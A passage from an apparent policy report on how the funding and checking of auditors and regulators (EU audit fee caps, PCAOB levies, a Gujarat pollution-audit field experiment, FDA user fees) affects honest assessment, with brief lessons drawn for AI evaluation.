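No client provides close to 15% of the fees of any of the largest accounting firms, so these rules mostly affect small firms. When a client provides much of one partner's or office's revenue, IESBA suggests internal or outside reviews and making sure the partner's pay doesn't depend heavily on that client, but it sets no numerical limit. The UK's audit regulator set one in its 2019 ethical standard. A firm could not audit a listed company that regularly provided more than 10% of its fees. If the partners did not share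 profits across the whole firm, the limit applied to the part of the firm that determined the lead partner's share. This reflects the incentives in Andersen's Houston office much better than a firm-wide test does.

### The 70% cap on other services

The EU's other limit is on an auditor's fees for services besides the audit. Once an auditor has provided permitted non-audit services to a client for three consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. If a company paid audit fees of €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million, an average of €1.1 million, the auditor may earn up to €770,000 from other services in the fourth year.

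Unlike the 15% test, this is a true ceiling, although national regulators may be able to waive it for up to two years. Enron would have exceeded it, since its payments to Andersen for other services were 108% of the audit fee. The cap is still fairly generous, because at the limit 41% of what the client pays its auditor is for services other than the audit, and a higher audit fee raises the cap. It also excludes services that the law requires the auditor to provide, and it doesn't apply to affiliated firms in the auditor's international network.

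The EU's list of banned services does cover services that the auditor's network provides to the client within the EU. It resembles the American list but also includes most tax services. Member states can allow some of these tax services if they have little or no effect on the accounts. PANA, Poland's audit regulator, explains in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026) that the bans apply whatever a service costs, so an auditor cannot justify a banned service by staying under the 70% cap. Both the EU regulation and the international code also ban audit fees that depend on the result.

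The EU also goes further than the United States on auditor rotation. A company must normally change its audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow 20 if it puts the work out to tender, or 24 if it hires joint auditors. The old firm then can't audit the company again for four years. Individual partners must leave the audit after seven years. The UK kept the 15% and 70% rules after Brexit in its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014).

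### Whether consulting fees bend audits

Starting in 2001, the SEC required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Researchers could then test the American concern about consulting for the first time, but the two best-known early studies had conflicting results.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used the first fee disclosures from about 3,000 companies. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to report earnings that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's normal business and that may reflect managers' accounting choices. Companies that paid higher audit fees were less likely to report such earnings and had smaller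 discretionary accruals.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied which financially distressed companies received a "going concern" opinion, an auditor's warning that the company may not survive the next year. The auditor decides whether to give this warning, and managers dislike it because it can scare off lenders. Auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to give it, which the researchers attributed to the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation.

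Discretionary accruals are a noisy sign of manipulation, since fast-growing or troubled companies can have unusual accruals without manipulating their accounts, and may also buy more consulting. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew adjusted accruals for company performance in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), much of the association between accruals and consulting disappeared. Going concern opinions are a less noisy measure, but they cover the cases where leniency is riskiest for auditors, who are likely to be sued if a company fails soon after a clean opinion. An auditor could be strict in those cases and still let a healthy client manipulate its profits.

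A third outcome is restatement, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no significant link between restatements and fees for financial information systems or internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Fees in a catch-all category of other services were associated with more restatements.

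These studies give only weak support to the view that consulting corrupted the typical audit. They don't rule out serious damage at a few companies, and a few were enough to cause the scandals. Because companies chose how much consulting to buy, none of the studies could isolate the effect of the fees.

### Dependence in the local office

The Enron case is a reason to look for bias in auditors' local offices. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) did so before the scandal and found that, contrary to critics' fears, the five largest firms treated clients that were important to a local office more conservatively than other clients. This was apparently because the failure of an important client would do more damage through lawsuits and lost reputation.

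Li (2009) compared going concern opinions from before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2001, a client's importance to the office made no clear difference to whether auditors issued one, but by 2003 they were more likely to issue one to important clients. Francis and Yu (2009), in *Big 4 Office Size and Audit Quality*, studied 285 offices of the four largest firms and found that larger offices gave more going concern opinions and had clients with less aggressive accounting. Larger offices may be more independent because each client matters less to them, but they also have more expertise, and the study could not fully separate the two effects.

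Evidence from China fits the critics' view better. Chinese audit reports name the individual auditors, so Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) could measure how much each client mattered to the person who signed. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to qualify the accounts of clients that were important to them personally. This pattern did not last after China strengthened investor protection in 2001. Results for whole offices were weaker, which is consistent with the pressure falling on individuals.

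These results suggest that a fixed percentage cap is a crude tool. An important client gives an auditor more to gain from being lenient, but it can also give the auditor more to lose if that leniency is exposed. Where lawsuits and regulators are a real threat, the second effect seems to be at least as large as the first.

### What inspections changed

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system for audits of public companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, every year if the firm has more than 100 public clients and at least every three years if it has fewer.

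Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries whose governments blocked them. Auditors open to inspection issued more going concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections became possible.

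DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in auditors' work on financial controls, the auditors became more willing to tell clients with faulty accounts that their controls were inadequate. Investors seem to have noticed the improvement. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of inspections and found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once a company's auditor came under the inspection regime. Oversight also seems to have driven out weak firms. More than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms, and DeFond and Lennox (2011) judged them to be of lower quality than those that stayed.

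This evidence is stronger than the evidence on fees, because much of it follows auditors before and after inspections began or compares them with similar uninspected auditors. But Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that clients hardly reacted to the published inspection reports. One likely reason is that the law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. Audit firms can also game inspections. KPMG hired PCAOB staff and used leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and other misconduct.

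### Replacing donations with a levy

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, used to depend on sales of its publications and on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. Companies and firms that disliked a proposed rule could threaten to stop contributing.

Donors to a standard setter may expect access in return. In early 2001, the foundation behind the new international accounting standards board asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account wrote to a colleague that Enron wanted to know whether the money would bring any "formal or informal access" to the standard-setting process.

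Sarbanes-Oxley made such requests unnecessary in the United States by creating two compulsory levies, called accounting support fees. One pays for the PCAOB and the other for the standard setter. The SEC recognised FASB for this purpose in April 2003, as an order in the Federal Register (2014) recounts. The current law, also published by GovInfo, divides the amount due from public companies in proportion to the market value of their shares:

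company's payment = total due × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all paying companies)

Public companies owe the PCAOB $280.3 million for 2026. A company with 0.1% of the total market value would pay about $280,000 if the formula treated all of them alike, but the rules distinguish between classes of payer. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the levy generally covers companies worth more than $75 million and investment funds worth more than $500 million. Brokers and dealers pay a separate portion based on their capital, and failing to pay either portion is illegal.

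The accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects contribute little to its budget. They pay registration and annual fees, which reduce the amount due from public companies, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Funding* explains. Their clients pay most of the cost, so a firm that objects to an inspection cannot reduce the inspectors' budget by withholding its money.

The PCAOB cannot keep the fines it imposes, so it has no financial reason to find fault. The money goes towards scholarships for accounting students. The PCAOB and the accounting standard-setter may raise money from other sources, but only if the SEC thinks this does not endanger their actual or perceived independence.

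The SEC must approve the PCAOB's whole budget, while it reviews FASB's fee but does not approve FASB's budget in the same way. FASB's levy has caused less controversy than the PCAOB's. The SEC found FASB's 2026 fee fair and reasonable, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026).

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year. The change would also have ended the levy (Ho, *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd rule*, 2025). The Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of bills that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The PCAOB survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled on 19 June that the plan broke this rule and would need 60 votes (Thomson Reuters,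 *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate*, 2025).

The SEC already had plenty of power over it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove board members at will, and in July 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair to resign. The SEC then approved a smaller budget in January 2026. Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026) gives the figures:

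| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Levy | about $375 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |

The chair's pay fell by 52%, to about $323,000, and other members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 over the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This budget would be 12% smaller than the one for 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

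Atkins called the SEC's oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on its authority and compared the levy to a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He has a point, because a body that can bill thousands of companies needs somebody to question its spending, and lower salaries don't necessarily mean worse inspections. But the same control lets the government of the day weaken an overseer without changing the law. Lawmakers who want a levy on AI developers will have to decide who pays it and who approves the overseer's budget.

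In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The SEC has also proposed exempting about 1,700 more companies from the yearly auditor's opinion on their financial controls, another requirement from 2002. The exemption would cover companies with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million, and every newly listed company for five years, even one worth over $1 trillion. Accounting firms are lobbying against the plan, which could cost them more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh,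 2026). In this case, auditors have a financial interest in more scrutiny of their clients, because they are paid to provide it.

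## A field experiment in Gujarat that changed who paid the auditor

Most of the evidence from credit ratings and company audits comes from clients that chose their own assessors, so it is hard to isolate the effect of payment. In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let four economists change how auditors were chosen and paid at randomly selected industrial plants, while the rest kept the existing system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the two groups over two years.

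### Audits that the plants bought

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court responded by ordering yearly environmental audits of heavily polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds studies of development programmes and helped to pay for this trial.) Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor's report went to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine the plant, close it or cut off its electricity.

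The system had safeguards, some stricter than those for company accounts. An audit firm could work for a plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. Each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. A team with 15 similar plants would have earned about 7% of its fees from each, well below the EU's 15% threshold for company auditors, so a cap on fee dependence would not have caught the problem.

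Nobody involved thought the audits were reliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry groups cited its inaction when they asked the court to abolish the audits.

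### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240, the control group, kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How much industry pays | The plant pays the whole fee | Nothing: the fee comes from a central pool of money raised for the study |
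| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| What payment depends on | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, and accuracy in the second |
| Who checks the work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of the readings |
| Who sees the result | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |

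The flat fee covered the average cost of a proper audit and a small profit. It attracted more auditors than the trial could use, so the researchers shared out the plants according to how many teams each audit firm had.

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or "backchecks". They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck. If the checks were independent, there was an 89% chance that a college would repeat at least one of ten invented readings. A single mismatch would prove little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, but an auditor whose readings were nearly always too low would stand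 out.

In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus cost the pool nothing extra.

Late that year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

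### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors were apparently writing down figures that would pass without looking suspicious, whether the plant was dirty or clean.

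At plants under the old system, auditors reported nearly 85% of readings across all the pollutants as within the legal limits, while the colleges found only 56%. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, reducing false reports of compliance by roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

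Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from more honest firms joining the trial. The same firm could be strict at one plant and lenient at another, which suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, unlike the unconscious bias that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found among accountants. Random assignment may also have weakened auditors' loyalty to the plants.

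### Cleaner plants, mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because it depends heavily on a few plants in the control group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

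Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above the limits to begin with. An honest audit changed a plant's behaviour only where it was likely to bring a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

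Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures tentative, and the estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution was incomplete.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial changed the payer, the method of choosing auditors, the fee and the amount of checking all at once. It had too few plants to test each change separately, so the results do not show that paying auditors from a central pool would have worked by itself.

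Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part of the reform would have worked alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work, even with some checking. A randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the package, which provides some evidence about its separate effect. During the first year, auditors in the new system reported steadily less pollution, which the researchers attribute to plants cleaning up. When the bonus started, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Plants are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier, so the bonus probably made auditors more truthful.

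But at the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned the plants and used each auditor's first-year readings to show how they would measure accuracy. Auditors may have responded partly to learning how closely their figures were being checked. The bonus also cannot explain the whole effect of the new system, since auditors in it were already reporting more pollution in the first season.

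Checking may work even if the client still pays. Late in the trial, some audit firms learned that a college had checked one of their plants under the old system. Their reports on plants in the control group then became more accurate, even though those plants still chose and paid the firms. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative, but it is the trial's most direct evidence on backchecks without a change in payment.

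### Fixed prices and free choice in New York

Vehicle emissions tests in New York State show what can happen when the fee is fixed but the client still chooses the tester. Drivers can go to any private garage that offers the test, and the state sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests carried out from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages and other testing stations.

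Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. After controlling for each car's age, model and mileage, an extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor seemed to have about three times that effect.

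The fixed price did not protect the integrity of the test because a regular customer's repair work is worth far more to a station than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded most strongly to competition.

The study was observational, and stations in busy areas could differ in other ways, but two patterns are difficult to explain without some cheating. Nearby competitors did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a utility, and so had no customers to lose. Competition also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules made it harder for a mechanic to get a pass by erasing stored fault codes just before the test.

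These results agree with Becker and Milbourn's finding that credit ratings rose as competition among agencies grew. They also suggest that a fixed fee offers little protection if clients can still take their business elsewhere.

### Who pays for a factory inspection

Evidence from inspections of working conditions comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditing companies to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. The brand, the factory or the factory's agent may pay for the inspection. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company.

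Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The study compared inspections of the same factory, so the difference was not simply due to better-run factories tending to pay for their own. Brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, and people at the auditing company said a factory's record did not influence who paid. That removes much of the usual problem of clients shopping for a lenient assessor.

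Who paid may not fully explain the result, because a brand that makes its suppliers pay may also care less about what the inspectors find, and the inspectors may know it. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the study shows that inspectors reported fewer violations but not how many they missed.

Who paid the auditor was associated with a smaller difference in reported violations than training was. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Inspectors also reported 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before, which supports rotating individuals. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on outside monitors, also lists long relationships, competition and the chance to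 sell a client other services among the causes of leniency.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and did not introduce the reforms until 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the plant nor an official can pick one. Plants once again pay the auditors, but at a fixed price. This arrangement is similar to Senator Franken's plan for credit ratings, under which companies would have kept paying for ratings but no longer chosen the agency.

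Gujarat did not adopt the backchecks. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors may have played a part. By the researchers' reasoning, the omission is serious, because random assignment does not stop a plant from bribing whichever auditor it gets. The results of the trial may not apply to a version without backchecks.

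Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits that call for random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company responsible for the project, so companies may still be able to choose their auditors in some cases. Experts warn that state pollution boards have little capacity to punish the violations that auditors report, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

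### What could work for AI evaluation

A fixed fee that covers the real cost of the work would suit AI evaluation as well as it suited auditing in Gujarat, whether the developer or one of the pooled funds proposed for AI paid it. If evaluators regularly offered to assess a frontier model for less than the tests cost to run, a regulator should suspect that they were skipping some of the tests or expected to earn the money back in another way.

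Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, and a team that tests for deceptive behaviour may know little about biological weapons. For some tests, an administrator might find only one or two qualified candidates. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work that requires such learning, such as financial audits.

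Backchecks could work very well for some AI tests. A developer can preserve the exact version of a model so that a second team can give it the same questions with the same settings, whereas a plant's emissions may change in the ten days between two visits. The scores may still differ, because models often answer with some randomness and skilled testers can get better performance from a model than careless ones. A low score from the first team might therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a wish to please the developer, but users of the report would want to know about either.

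The second team would need the same access as the first. In Gujarat, the colleges could arrive unannounced because they had the regulator's backing, but an AI developer can usually refuse access unless a law or contract obliges it to cooperate. The second team would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one the developer released. Gujarat's auditors had a similar problem because they arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit.

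The biggest difference is that somebody else can measure a pollutant's concentration, while the risk from an AI model often has no known true value to check an assessment against. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic, or whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. A second assessor can offer only another opinion, which can't settle a disagreement and may repeat the first assessor's mistake.

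This would make an accuracy bonus risky for judgments of that kind. With no true value to compare against, an administrator might pay assessors for agreeing with one another, which would give them a reason to guess what the others would say. An assessor who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would lose money. A bonus would be safer for claims that someone can check, such as a test score or the amount of computing power used in training.

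## Drug companies' fees and the US Food and Drug Administration

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. The company pays for the review but, unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat, cannot choose who does it. But drug companies have influence as a group, because every five years they negotiate with the FDA over what it will do in return for their fees.

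### What companies pay

Before 1992, taxpayers paid for the FDA's drug reviews. A 1962 law required the FDA to decide within 180 days, but the agency had too few staff and usually took much longer. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews in 1992 took more than 29 months on average, and regulators in other countries were the first to approve 70% of new medicines. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Congress has renewed the law six times, most recently in 2022.

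Companies now pay an application fee when they submit a drug for review and a yearly programme fee on each eligible product that the FDA has already approved. RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, gives the application fee for the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025) as $4.3 million if the application needs clinical data and half that if it doesn't. The programme fee for 2025 is just over $400,000 per product. The FDA sets the rates so that programme fees bring in 80% of the fee revenue.

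A company must pay the application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. Only approved products owe the programme fee, but an extra approval adds little to the FDA's income. The FDA calculates this fee by dividing a revenue target, set by a formula in the law, among the products it expects to charge, so an extra approval mostly lowers the fee on every other product. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* explains that the agency pools the fees, so no company pays for its own reviewers.

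Many applicants pay no fee. In 2025, waivers and exceptions covered about 43% of applications, counting each half-fee application as half an application. Most of these waivers and exceptions were for rare-disease drugs and small companies' first applications.

No single company provides much of the money. A company with 100 fee-paying products and two new applications would have paid about $49 million in 2025, or 3% of the total. This is far below the 15% at which European rules treat a company auditor as dependent on a client. However, the industry as a whole pays for most of the work.

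### How much of the FDA industry pays for

Reported figures for the industry's share vary because they are based on different budgets. The first row of the table covers the programme that PDUFA pays for, which reviews new prescription drugs and does some related work. The other figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

| Budget | Fiscal year | From fees | Total | Fee share |
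|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDUFA drug review programme | 2025 | $1.36 billion | $1.76 billion | 77% |
| All human drug work, including generics | 2025 | $1.70 billion | $2.43 billion | 70% |
| Whole agency | 2025 | $3.45 billion | $7.03 billion | 49% |
| Whole agency | 2026 | $3.64 billion | $7.07 billion | 52% |

The figures for the whole agency include fees from other industries. Tobacco companies alone pay almost $700 million a year, while taxpayers fund nearly all of the FDA's work on food.

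Fees have grown much faster than public funding. Fees paid for 7% of the PDUFA programme in 1993, its first year. Before adjusting for inflation, fees across the whole agency rose by 32% between 2021 and 2026, while Congress's contribution rose by 4%.

### Deadlines in return for fees

In return for the fees, the FDA commits to goals, most importantly deadlines for reviews. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months. The goal is six months for priority applications, which are for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments (Federal Register, 2025). The review period for these new drugs starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

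To meet a deadline, the FDA has to make a decision, but it doesn't have to approve the drug. It can instead send a "complete response letter", which explains why it cannot approve the application as it stands. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, argues on similar grounds that the fees don't change safety standards or make the FDA take shortcuts.

The FDA faces no fine for missing a goal, but it must negotiate its next agreement with the same companies within five years. The agency and the companies write the new goals into a "commitment letter", which goes to Congress with proposed changes to the fees. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) notes that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. Members of Congress could rewrite them, but they treat the renewal as a bill that must pass because the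 FDA would otherwise lose much of its budget.

Patients and independent researchers have a much smaller role. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 negotiating sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three meetings with other groups over about the same period. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, objects that people outside industry cannot attend the negotiations. It wants Congress to provide more money and cut the fees to as near zero as possible.

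The FDA publishes minutes, which show both sides giving way. It wanted to charge companies a $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trials abroad. By April 2026 the companies had got this replaced with a $2 million discount for running those trials in the US, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). But the FDA's leaders refused to discuss the industry's proposals to cap the inflation adjustment at 1.5% and to end the increases that cover a growing workload.

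Negotiation also affects which work the FDA does. At first the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, the work companies most wanted to speed up, and not on looking for side effects after approval. Later renewals allowed this, and the 2007 renewal provided extra money for it, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

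### A floor under public funding

Congress wanted the fees to add to public funding, not replace it, so PDUFA includes a co-funding rule. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only if public funding stays above minimum levels, known as triggers. One trigger covers the FDA's overall appropriation for salaries and expenses. The other covers the public money the agency spends on drug review. Both are set at the 1997 amount, adjusted for inflation.

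The drug review trigger works like this:

minimum public spending = 1997 public spending × adjustment factor

The FDA spent $148 million of public money on drug review in 1997. Adjusting that figure by a factor of about 1.94 set the 2025 minimum at $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Its overall appropriation, which had a separate minimum, was more than twice the amount required.

The rule has kept Congress from withdrawing its money as the fees came in, but it has not kept the industry's share from rising. The minimum rises only with inflation, while fees can also grow to pay for new staff and extra work. In 2025 the minimum was only 16% of what the programme spent. Congress could have cut its contribution to that level and let fees cover the other 84% without breaking the rule. If it had to match the industry's money, as the government does at the Health Effects Institute, an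 air pollution research body, its contribution would have been $879 million. A legislature that wanted to limit the industry's share of an AI regulator's budget would need to set its own minimum contribution as a percentage of that budget.

The triggers also make a small cut in public funding very expensive. The law allows a shortfall of up to 5% on drug review spending, or about $14 million in 2025. A larger one could cost the FDA about $1.4 billion in fees. That gives Congress a strong reason to maintain funding, but it also makes the FDA protect drug review by cutting its other work. In 2025 agency staff feared that a spending bill in the House of Representatives would force such cuts, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026*.

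In the latest negotiations, the FDA proposed raising the permitted shortfall to 15%, the level that already applies to its fees for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs. The FDA (2025) minutes for 13 November record its warning that missing the spending trigger would have "catastrophic impacts". The companies defended public funding of their regulator, objecting that a looser rule would let Congress cut its contribution. In the FDA (2025) minutes for 4 December, they add that they could end up paying an even larger share.

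### Faster reviews and their benefits

Reviews became much faster after 1992. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (US General Accounting Office, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The Chamber of Commerce now puts the median at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. Those figures match the FDA's goals plus the 60-day check, which suggests the deadlines largely determine when the agency decides.

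The Chamber, which represents businesses that benefit from quick approvals, also reports that the United States now approves about 70% of new medicines before any other country does. Americans get those drugs sooner, but they are more likely to be the first large group of patients to experience any rare side effects.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the benefits of earlier access to drugs against the harm. They estimated from drug sales that earlier access was worth a total of $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 per life-year. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted during the first ten years of user fees and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, those drugs caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 life-years.

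On these figures, PDUFA's benefits clearly exceeded its harms. But sales are an imperfect measure of health, since patients and insurers also buy drugs that turn out to work poorly. The estimate of harm also leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market, perhaps with a stronger warning.

Withdrawals don't show an obvious fall in safety either. The General Accounting Office found that companies withdrew 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1986 to 1992 for safety reasons, and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. With so few withdrawals, this comparison could miss a real change. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) used reports of serious side effects, which are far more common, and found more of them for drugs that had received faster reviews.

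### Approvals just before the deadline

Once PDUFA took effect, the FDA made many of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline. If reviewers were rushing to finish, drugs approved then should have had more problems later. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested this by comparing drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

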